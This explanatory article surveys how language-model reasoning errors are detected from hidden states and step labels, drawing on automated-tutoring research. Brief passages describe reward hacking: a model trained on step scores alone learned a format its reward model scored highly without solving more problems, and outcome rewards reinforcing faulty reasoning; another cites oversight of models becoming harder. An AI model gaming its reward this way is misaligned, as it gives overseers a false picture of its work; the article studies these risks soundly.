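# Detecting Reasoning Errors from a Language Model's Internal States, with Lessons from Automated Tutoring

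## Background: reasoning steps, internal states and step-by-step supervision

Large language models usually work through hard questions in writing before answering. The written reasoning often contains mistakes, only some of which make the answer wrong. Researchers can look for these mistakes in the text or in the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes to produce each word. A small classifier can use these numbers to check for mistakes while the model runs. Researchers study how well internal states indicate whether the reasoning is sound, and whether such a classifier is accurate enough to supervise a model step by step.

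Take a made-up problem. A school has 4 boxes of 13 pencils. It gives 27 pencils to one class and shares the rest equally among 5 pupils. How many does each pupil get? A model might write:

1. Four boxes of 13 make 4 × 13 = 52 pencils.
2. Taking away 27 leaves 52 − 27 = 35.
3. Shared among 5 pupils, that is 35 ÷ 5 = 7 each.
4. The answer is 7.

The right answer is 5, because 52 − 27 is 25. A reasoning trace is all the text a model writes in one attempt at a problem. Each numbered line here is a step, the unit that a person or program judges on its own. Real traces are rarely divided this neatly. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) treats every sentence as a step when a model reasons freely. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at blank lines and merges the pieces until each has at least 400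 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A prefix is the trace from its start through a given step, so lines 1 and 2 together are a prefix.

Step 2 is wrong. Step 3 is harder to judge, because it divides correctly but starts from 35, which is wrong. It has local validity, meaning that it follows from the earlier steps. We can also judge a trace by how often it leads to the correct answer. Suppose we stop the model after step 2 and let it continue eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Each continuation is called a rollout. The continuation value of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it reaches the correct answer. If two of the eight rollouts correct the error and end at 5, the estimated continuation value is 2/8, or 0.25. Local validity and continuation value can differ for the same step, since a model may recover from an error or write a true line that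 doesn't help it reach the answer.

### Supervising the answer or the steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a task in ordinary language. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared them on harder mathematics. On the pencil trace, outcome supervision only marks the final answer wrong, but process supervision approves step 1 and rejects step 2. Lightman and colleagues stress the advantage of feedback that gives the exact location of the error.

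It can also catch right answers that rest on bad reasoning. Suppose the model had also made a mistake in step 3 and written 35 ÷ 5 = 5. The second mistake would cancel the first, and any check of the final answer would pass the trace. Uesato and colleagues were thinking of classrooms. Software can easily discard a worked solution that ends in the wrong number, but it has much more trouble with one that reaches the right number after a false step.

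Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens, using synthetic grade-school problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. They trained small models only on valid traces, then tested them on longer problems than any in training. At the hardest level, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The models had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a tiny fraction of what a current system has, so the percentage should not be applied to current systems, although the incentive behind it still applies. As Puduppully and colleagues point out, prominent published recipes for training reasoning models, such as those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi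 K1.5, mainly reward the outcome, and a reward for correct answers does not require a valid derivation.

Process supervision requires a way to judge each reasoning step. People can do this, but their work is slow and expensive, so the usual substitute is a process reward model (PRM), a separate model that reads the text of a trace and scores each step. The alternative is to judge the steps using the internal states of the model that wrote the trace.

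### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called a hidden state or activation. The hidden state at the last token of step 2 can carry information from the whole problem and everything the model has written so far, because the model uses such states to choose its next word. Researchers choose which hidden state to read. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, use the last layer at the last token of each stretch of reasoning that ends in an answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try several layers and keep the one that works best.

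A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. The linear version goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate classifier to the output of each layer, made sure that none of them influenced the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. For reasoning errors, Yuan and colleagues write the linear probe as

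p(error | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state of two numbers, h = (1.5, −0.5), weights w = (0.8, −1.2) and b = −0.4, the sum is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.4, and the probe outputs about 0.80. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs match a set of labelled examples as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights to stop the probe from memorising the examples. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on 100 problems.

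The labels determine what "error" means in the formula. Here the label is 1 if the trace ends in a wrong answer, so a probe applied at the end of step 1 estimates how likely the attempt is to fail. In the pencil trace, this estimate could correctly be high at step 1 even though that step contains no mistake. The per-step scores therefore don't measure whether each step is correct, though they are easy to read that way.

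If a probe of any kind predicts errors well, the hidden state contains information about errors that a classifier can extract. This does not show that the model uses the information, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Two ways to score a detector

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose a probe gives two faulty steps scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four sound steps scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The step at 0.9 scores higher than all four sound steps and the step at 0.4 scores higher than three, so the faulty step scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, and AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

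PR-AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve) is based on precision, the share of flagged steps that are faulty. Precision is calculated at each faulty step, going down the ranking from the top, and these values are then averaged. The two faulty steps rank first and third, so their precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83.

AUROC and PR-AUC diverge when errors are rare. Suppose we replace each sound step with ten copies of itself, so that 2 of 42 steps are faulty. AUROC stays at 0.875, because the faulty steps still rank above the sound ones in the same share of pairs. But PR-AUC drops to 0.58, because ten sound steps now rank between the two faulty ones and precision at the second falls to 2/12. Someone checking the flagged steps in order would go through ten false alarms before reaching the second error.

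The chance level of PR-AUC also varies, because it equals the share of faulty cases. Ni and colleagues report that, for one 8-billion-parameter model, random scoring gets 0.061 on grade-school mathematics problems and 0.588 on meeting-planning tasks, where the model errs far more often. One of their probes scores 0.673 on the mathematics and 0.819 on the planning, so it beats chance by a wider margin on the mathematics despite the lower score.

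Neither measure determines the score at which a trace should be flagged. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on final answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on an 8-billion-parameter model. When they flagged only traces to which the probe gave a below 50% chance of being correct, it missed 81% of the failed traces in which a single step had made the right answer unreachable.

### Why look inside at all

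The most obvious reason to check reasoning from internal states is that it takes less computation than running a PRM. According to Ni and colleagues, a typical PRM has between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and has to run alongside the model it checks. Their own probes are small nonlinear neural networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, and they read hidden states that the model already computes as it writes. Labelling the training steps cost about $200, and training took 4 hours on one GPU-class chip. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) sets this line of work the goal of finding the first error in a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network), without a separately trained verifier.

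Hidden states may also contain information that the text does not. Yuan and colleagues used only the first step to predict whether the whole trace would fail. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 and their text classifier 0.59, but the text classifier was a weak baseline that only weighed word frequencies. Subhnil and colleagues used a stronger baseline, built on eleven features of the complete trace, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.77 and the probe 0.81. The difference was smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum that would count. So the hidden states probably do add information, but how much depends heavily on the strength of the text baseline.

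The last reason is that models may stop writing down their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers monitor these systems are weakening. A probe does not need a written step to produce a score. Zhang and colleagues found that their probe could predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. A tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning, the probe's accuracy was already within about 14 points of its 79% peak. But their models wrote out all their reasoning, and the labels came from the written answers, so the study does not show whether a probe would work as well on a model that reasons silently.

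### The tutor's version of the problem

A tutor, human or software, has to infer what a student understands from the student's written working. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes tutoring as a loop in which the tutor estimates the learner's state, chooses an action to suit it, and gets new evidence from what the learner does next. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), an established method, keeps a running probability that the student has mastered each skill, although nobody can observe mastery directly. Adak and colleagues make two further points that also apply to a probe's score: mastery leaves out a good deal, including misconceptions and confusion, and a tutor's estimate of the learner needs checking against independent evidence before anyone relies on it.

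Tutoring is a limited comparison because researchers can read a model's activations directly, whereas a tutor cannot read a student's brain. Researchers can also restart a model from the same prefix a hundred times, which cannot be done with a student. But the activations are unlabeled, which limits how much this access helps. A probe has to be trained to detect errors using verdicts on the text or on the final answer, so unreliable verdicts make the probe unreliable.

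### Detecting, locating and naming an error

"Finding the error" can mean detecting it, locating it or naming it, and a detector may do one without the others. In the pencil trace, detecting the error means saying that something in the attempt went wrong, locating it means pointing to step 2, and naming it means saying what kind of mistake step 2 contains. The wrong number is a clue to the kind of mistake, because someone who takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 7 − 2 and 5 − 2, gets 35. Tutoring researchers call a precise faulty procedure like this a "bug". A tutor who recognises the bug can teach borrowing, but one who knows only that step 2 is wrong will ask the student to try again, and a student with this bug will get 35 again.

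Studies of students and studies of models both use this division. In *MathEDU* (2025), a project on feedback for mathematics students, a tutoring model classifies the answer as right or wrong, identifies the incorrect equations, and then writes an explanation. For *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a test of how well language models can grade solutions, human annotators recorded whether each solution was correct, where its first error occurred, and what caused it.

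Language models' errors can also be classified by the remedy they need. Subhnil and colleagues sort failed traces into those on problems the model cannot solve at all, those on problems it would solve on another attempt, and those that were recoverable until one step ruined them. Only the last group has a decisive step to find. Probes on the model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.81 for detection, but no single probe on the same states located the decisive step more accurately than a rule that picks a late step based only on the trace's length.

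## Whether checking steps works better than checking answers

Finding the faulty step is worthwhile only if feedback on steps achieves something that feedback on answers does not. Education researchers tested whether it does with students for decades before anyone tried it on language models, and their results are more mixed than one might expect given the popularity of process supervision.

### Tutoring by answers and tutoring by steps

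An answer-based tutoring program receives only the student's final answer. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a page from a learning-science research centre, gives the example of WebAssign. Students solve physics homework on paper and type in the answer, and the program marks it right or wrong and may add a hint. A step-based program also receives the student's working. In Andes, another physics program, students draw axes and vectors and type each equation, and the program responds to every entry. On the pencil problem, WebAssign would reject the answer 7, while a program like Andes would reject 52 − 27 = 35 as soon as the student typed it. Substep-based programs hold a typed conversation with the student about the reasoning within a single step.

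Many researchers expected students to learn more from finer-grained feedback. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, explains why (ITS are intelligent tutoring systems, most of which give feedback on each step or on something smaller). A student makes a chain of inferences between one piece of feedback and the next. If feedback comes only on the final answer, a student who is told it is wrong has to search the whole chain for the mistake. If feedback comes on each step, the chain is short and the mistake is easy to find and fix. By this reasoning, a human tutor, who can intervene at any moment, should teach better than any program.

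VanLehn tested this belief by reviewing experiments that compared human tutoring, computer tutoring and no tutoring. He sorted the programs by how finely they interact with the student. The "no tutoring" groups still received instruction in the same content, often as a text to read. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The common belief was that the effect size is 0.3 for answer-based programs, 1.0 for intelligent tutoring systems and 2.0 for human tutors. The table gives the mean effect sizes VanLehn found for each kind of tutoring against each alternative. Brackets show the number of effects behind each mean and the share of them that were statistically reliable.

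| Kind of tutoring | Against no tutoring | Against answer-based | Against step-based | Against substep-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 (165; 40%) | – | – | – |
| Step-based | 0.76 (28; 68%) | 0.40 (2; 50%) | – | – |
| Substep-based | 0.40 (26; 54%) | 0.32 (6; 33%) | 0.16 (11; 0%) | – |
| Human | 0.79 (10; 80%) | −0.04 (1; 0%) | 0.21 (10; 30%) | −0.12 (5; 0%) |

Step-based programs have more than twice the effect of answer-based ones (0.76 against 0.31), but the two figures come from different experiments with different students and tests. Only two effects come from direct comparisons of the two kinds of program, and only one was reliable. The substep results show that indirect comparisons can mislead. Substep programs appear about half as effective as step-based ones when each is compared with no tutoring, yet they did slightly better when researchers tested the two against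 each other. The evidence favours checking steps over checking answers, but less strongly than the gap between 0.76 and 0.31 implies.

Tutoring in units smaller than a step added little. Human, substep-based and step-based tutoring work about equally well, and all three work better than answer-based tutoring, a pattern VanLehn calls the interaction plateau. The 0.21 advantage of human tutors over step-based programs is small, though three of the ten effects were reliable. In seven experiments on physics explanations, he and his colleagues gave every group the same content and varied only the response to a wrong or missing step. Some students talked to a human tutor, some talked to a dialogue program, and some read a short text. These groups usually learned equally well.

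His explanation is that human tutors and step-based programs both give hints and feedback, the two elements of tutoring with strong evidence behind them. Human tutors could also diagnose the student's thinking in detail, but they rarely do. According to VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, tutors spot errors accurately and then teach the correct knowledge again. This is enough for most students, who can usually fix a mistake once they know which step is wrong. The explanation also fits the main exception in the seven experiments, where human tutors beat the step-based program when students who had never taken physics worked with material written for those who had.

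A later meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), reports a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching across 50 controlled evaluations. The gain depended heavily on whether the evaluators used their own test or a standardised one, so some of it probably reflects practice on the kind of question tested.

### How soon the feedback should come

Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, varied the timing of step feedback in the Lisp Tutor. This program teaches the programming language Lisp and compares each symbol a student types with rules for correct moves and typical mistakes. Fifty-five students did 20 exercises with one of four versions. The first interrupted at every error and required a correction. The second put the error in bold and let the student carry on. The third checked the code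 only on request. The fourth gave no help with the steps, though students could still run their code. The four groups did not differ significantly on the test afterwards.

With about 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and most students could eventually solve these exercises unaided. In 1991 the same researchers repeated the comparison over five lessons that progressed to much harder material. The three groups with step feedback averaged 55% to 58% on the tests, and the group without it averaged 43%. The unaided students had failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, which may fully explain their lower scores. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, again found that the three groups with step feedback did equally well on tests, and that the group that got it immediately finished the problems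 fastest.

So step feedback helped students reach a correct solution, and its timing mostly affected how long they took. For learning facts, delayed feedback can be better. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, cite a meta-analysis in which it worked better than immediate feedback in seven of eight timing studies.

The 1990 experiment also found that test scores depended more on a student's general ability as help decreased. Students rarely sought help on their own. Only 3 of the 11 who could ask the program to check their code ever did.

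### The early experiments on language models

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One model learned to imitate full written solutions, a form of process supervision, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. The two got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%, but 11.4% of the first model's correct answers had a faulty step in their reasoning, compared with 19.8% of the second's. The best systems in the study, which added learned reward models, cut the share of correct answers with a faulty step to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work, and the share of wrong answers to 12.7%, from 16.8%.

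A reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right also reduced faulty reasoning, because its scores tracked the correctness of steps quite closely. This complicates the case for step labels, but Uesato and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other domains, because in simple arithmetic recognising a sound step may be the easiest way to predict the answer.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on competition mathematics. A language model generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one. The process reward model, trained on about 800,000 human judgments of single steps, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 224 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, the figures were 72.9%,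 63.8% and 61.3%.

The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds learned from the same solutions, with the large process reward model supplying labels in place of humans. The models trained on step labels again did better. Current models solve nearly all of these competition problems without such help, so the percentages are out of date. The study's design matters more, because the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the step scores. The study showed that training on step labels produces a better judge for choosing among finished solutions. It graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so it did not measure whether their reasoning was sound.

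### Step rewards when a program can check the answer

A common method for training on automatically checked answers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G answers to one problem, a program gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and each answer gets the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in about two-thirds of groups (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

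*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores to fill this gap. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it runs ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, it uses a process reward model instead. For each step, it adds up the scores from that step to the end of the trace and compares the total with the group's average. Groups with only wrong answers were common in the paper's experiments. After one training pass through a standard set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model still failed every attempt on 39.3% of them, down from 41.7% before training.

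They report an average improvement of about 12% for this model, but that is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains over GRPO on six benchmarks range from 0 to 3.6 and average 1.6. Most of the 12% comes from one contest of 30 problems, where the score rose from 6.67% to 10% because the model solved one more problem. The average gain was larger on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but a variant of GRPO that uses only the answers did better on two of the six benchmarks.

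Their way of summing scores can also give a faulty step more credit than a valid step that scored higher. Suppose the process reward model scores the four steps of the pencil trace 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The totals from each step onward are 1.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, so the faulty subtraction gets 0.6 and the valid division after it gets 0.5.

When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer check with the product of the step scores, the smaller model's accuracy on grade-school problems was 31%, compared with 71% under ordinary GRPO. The larger model lost less than a point on the same problems. In a separate test, the model trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but 0.03 from an independent one, while VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Fewer than 2% of answers were correct under either method. The model trained on step scores alone had learned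 to write in ways that its training reward model scored highly, including a tidy step-by-step format, without getting more answers right.

Adak and colleagues describe the same trade-off in training language models to tutor. Frequent local rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to game, while delayed measures of what a student learned are closer to the goal but noisy.

DeepSeek's developers reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. They listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, judging them useful for ranking finished answers but not worth the added computation and the risk of the model gaming the scores in large-scale training. Overall, there is good evidence that step scores help select answers. When they are used to train a model whose answers a program can already check, the gains so far are small, and it seems essential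 to give the answer check priority over the step scores.

### How far the comparison with students holds

VanLehn's argument about long chains applies quite well to models. Ordinary GRPO penalizes every token in a failed trace equally, including those in the sound steps. Step feedback can limit the correction to the faulty step, for both models and students.

Students and models use feedback differently. A student who learns that step 2 is wrong can reread it, work out why and try again, and the interaction plateau depends on that repair. In training, a score only changes how likely the model is to produce certain tokens, so there is no particular reason to expect the benefit of finer feedback to level off at the size of a step. A model can also make thousands of attempts. Sound steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so rewards for answers can gradually make sound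 steps more likely without anyone marking them. Students do too few problems to learn this way.

The checkers also differ. The Lisp Tutor used hand-written rules, and in the 1991 comparison only about 5% of the finished programs it did not recognise turned out to work. A process reward model is a trained network that makes errors, and training against it pushes the language model toward solutions it wrongly scores highly. A score can therefore be good for selecting among existing solutions, where it only has to rank what the model already writes, but bad for training, where it also has to stay accurate as training changes that writing to raise the score.

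### When checking steps pays

Checking steps has a greater advantage over checking answers when reasoning traces are long or problems are hard. A single verdict on a trace of several hundred steps gives very little information about any one of them, and on hard problems the verdict is nearly always "wrong". The early experiments fit this pattern. Checking steps made little difference to final answers on grade-school problems and a clear difference on competition problems, but the grade-school experiment compared ways of training a model and the competition experiment compared ways of choosing among its answers.

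Step checking is also more useful when no program can check the answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, contrast mathematics and code with creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality depends on context. Human review gets more expensive as traces grow, so a cheap check on each step is attractive. But step checking is also riskier in these areas, because it can't use VeriGate's safeguard of trusting the answer whenever it is informative.

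Checking steps has the clearest advantage over checking answers when a model reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, which an answer check cannot catch. More attempts do not help, because training on the answer check reinforces the faulty step each time it leads to a right answer. These errors matter wherever people rely on the reasoning itself, as when a student studies a model's solution. But the step labels must record whether each step follows from the ones before it, because labels based on the final answer would also mark the faulty step as correct.

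## Deciding what counts as a faulty step and labelling it

A detector learns from labelled steps, and researchers define the faulty step in at least three ways. It can be the first locally invalid step, meaning the first that is false or doesn't follow from what came before; the step that lowers the continuation value most; or the step after which no rollout reaches the correct answer. These may be three different steps in a single trace.

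### One trace, three faulty steps

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. The 6 multiples of 15 are in both groups, so we subtract them once and get 47. The table shows an invented trace with the results of eight rollouts after each step. Before step 1, six of eight rollouts succeed.

| Step | What the model writes | Successful rollouts |
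|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3. | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | There are 25 multiples of 5. | 5 of 8 |
| 3 | Check: 5 × 20 = 100, so there are 20 multiples of 5, not 25. | 6 of 8 |
| 4 | The two counts add up to 33 + 20 = 53. | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | So 53 numbers are divisible by 3 or 5. | 0 of 8 |

Step 2 is the first locally invalid step. It does little harm because most rollouts correct the mistake, as the model itself does in step 3. A teacher would mark steps 2 and 5 as wrong, but the continuation value falls most at step 4, where the sum 33 + 20 = 53 is correct. Once the model has written this total, it usually gives it as the answer without subtracting the numbers it counted twice. One rollout from step 4 still subtracts them, but none does after step 5.

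Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the attempt will succeed. A model trained on continuation values is in effect a value model. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, add that step rewards learned from final answers measure usefulness, so they can reward a useful but incorrect step.

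Continuation value also depends on which model writes the rollouts. A stronger model might account for the double counting after step 4 seven times out of eight, but step 2 would be just as false. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to rollout labels because a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. The objection is sound if the goal is to check the reasoning, but weaker if the goal is to predict whether this particular model is about to fail.

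Labelling steps for local validity requires rules for steps that follow an error. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2, the later algebra may be flawless but still use the wrong x, and people can reasonably disagree about whether those later steps are correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 labelled solutions to mathematics problems, marks only the earliest error. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, also labels later steps, with a separate "cascading error" label for a step that relies on a false premise from an earlier one. Exam markers do something similar when they give credit for correct work on a wrong number carried forward.

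Exploratory steps are also hard to label. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, don't count it as an error when a model tries an approach, finds that it fails and drops it. They do count a false claim made while exploring, so step 2 is an error under their rule even though the model takes it back. They also accept a plausible claim that lacks a proof, whereas *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. The same step can therefore have different labels in the two datasets.

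In one variant of the no-success definition, Subhnil and colleagues look for the first step where the measured continuation value is at most 0.1 and every later measured value in the trace is too. They check the later values because, with few rollouts, a prefix can score zero even when a later prefix scores well above zero.

### How well human annotators agree

Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. These experts hesitated over Olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts chose the same label. Among the remaining faulty solutions, the first three experts had all agreed on 66.7% for grade-school problems and 47.8%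 for the hardest problems. Actual agreement was lower because these figures exclude the discarded solutions.

The experts also found faulty steps in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those for the hardest set. The models that wrote these solutions are now old, but the higher error rate on harder problems supports labelling steps separately from answers.

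Yeadon and colleagues used physics questions that are difficult for frontier models. In a pilot study, six annotators independently labelled 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% of the time to within one step. In the main study, the researchers compared labels from physicists with labels from a structured debate between two language models. Where both labels gave a faulty step, the steps matched 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. The lead author resolved the disagreements without seeing the source of each label.

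On the puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*, pairs of evaluators agreed 89% to 93% of the time. But annotators who agree on most steps can still disagree about at least one step in many traces. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which studies questions that require combining several facts, two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on each kind of yes-or-no judgment, yet they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of the responses. This happens because each additional step is another chance to disagree. If two people agree on 97% of steps, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on every step of a ten-step trace only 74% of the time.

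Faulty steps are even harder to label in long traces. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators looked for the step that caused a failure in long records of AI agents at work. The steps that two annotators chose were a median of 5 steps apart, and for a quarter of the pairs they were at least 46 apart. In *ARBOR* (2026), four annotators checked steps that an automatic method had flagged in long reasoning traces. They confirmed 110 of the 176 steps they reached a decision on, and couldn't decide some others from the text.

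These agreement figures limit what a test of a detector can show. If two experts mark the same step as faulty half the time, a detector that matches one of them half the time may be doing as well as the other expert. A fairer report would score detecting an error separately from locating it, and give human agreement for both.

### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts. For each step, a model called the completer writes eight continuations, and a program compares their answers with the known one. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach it. In the invented trace, the hard labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so step 2 is labelled correct despite its false count. The soft labels are 0.75, 0.625, 0.75, 0.125 and 0.

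The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. They also labelled 160 grade-school steps by hand, and hard labels from four rollouts matched 86% of them. Using more rollouts reduced the agreement. A hard label marks a step as correct if even one rollout succeeds, so extra rollouts make a faulty step more likely to be marked correct. If 10% of continuations recover from an error, the chance that at least one does is 34% with 4 rollouts, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16.

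The match is much worse on harder problems. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected for competition mathematics, and the two sets agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the completer. Some wrong steps were labelled correct because the completer later fixed them, and some correct steps were labelled wrong because the completer then made a mistake of its own. To reduce the first kind of error, the researchers had a language model read each successful rollout and discard those that had succeeded by retracting the step in question, which raised agreement to between 67% and 71%.

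Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found the same two biases in where labels place the error. They ran eight rollouts per step on the *ProcessBench* solutions, using four small models as completers. Labels that came too early were mostly on problems the completer usually got wrong, since it could fail even from a correct prefix. Labels came too late when the completer could repair the first mistake but not later ones.

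Rollouts also take a lot of compute, since running eight for each step of a ten-step trace makes 80. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number with a binary search. The search tests the middle of the trace, then repeats in the second half if any rollout succeeds and in the first half if none does. Ten steps take about four tests, or 32 rollouts. In the invented trace, some rollouts from step 3 would succeed, so the search would move on to later steps and never go back to step 2.

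Finally, a rate from eight rollouts is a rough estimate. If the true continuation value is p and the n rollouts are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With eight rollouts, the standard error is 0.18 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.1. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts. In the invented trace, the fall at step 2, from 6/8 to 5/8, is 0.125, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.23, so the fall could easily be chance. The fall at step 4 is 0.625, more than three times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real.

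The step after which no rollout succeeds is less certain. If the true success rate after step 4 is 1/8, there is a 34% chance that all eight rollouts in a fresh set would fail, which would move the label from step 5 to step 4. Hard labels that rest on a single success are unreliable for the same reason. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the general result that a positive label is less reliable when fewer of its rollouts succeeded.

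Subhnil and colleagues could check how much this matters because they had labelled some traces twice, with different numbers of rollouts. Of the 815 traces in both sets that had a decisive step under one set of labels, 84 were in a different category of failure under the other. They think label noise is the main limit on their results for locating errors.

### Labels from a model acting as judge

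A language model can also read each step and judge it directly, which is how Ni and colleagues cheaply labelled the training steps for their probes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives by training a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each kind of label and testing each model on *ProcessBench*. The *ProcessBench* F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the first error in faulty solutions and one for accepting solutions with no errors.

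| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest problems | Average F1, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels worked best on the easy problems and worst on the hardest. Human labels did best overall with less than a third of the data. Rollouts and the judge can be compared directly because both labelled the same solutions, but the human labels came from a different dataset. They also had an advantage because the test is likewise based on human judgments of where the first error occurs.

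The judge and the rollouts placed the error at the same step, or agreed that there was none, in only about 40% of the solutions. Training on that 40% alone worked about as well as training on everything the judge had labelled. So it seems better to discard labels when two methods disagree than to keep them for a larger training set.

Judges that are given the correct answer have their own bias. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as judges. Telling them the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy, which weights faulty and sound traces equally, from 0.637 to 0.796. But the judges improved only at catching errors in traces with wrong answers, with no evidence of improvement on the 24 traces that reached the right answer through a faulty step.

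The researchers then gave seven of the judges false answer keys. When the key matched a trace's own wrong answer, the judges flagged the trace 66 percentage points less often than with the true key. When the key contradicted a sound trace, they flagged it 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new cases they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A judge with an answer key can therefore produce step labels that seem to come from checking the reasoning when it has only compared the final answer with the key.

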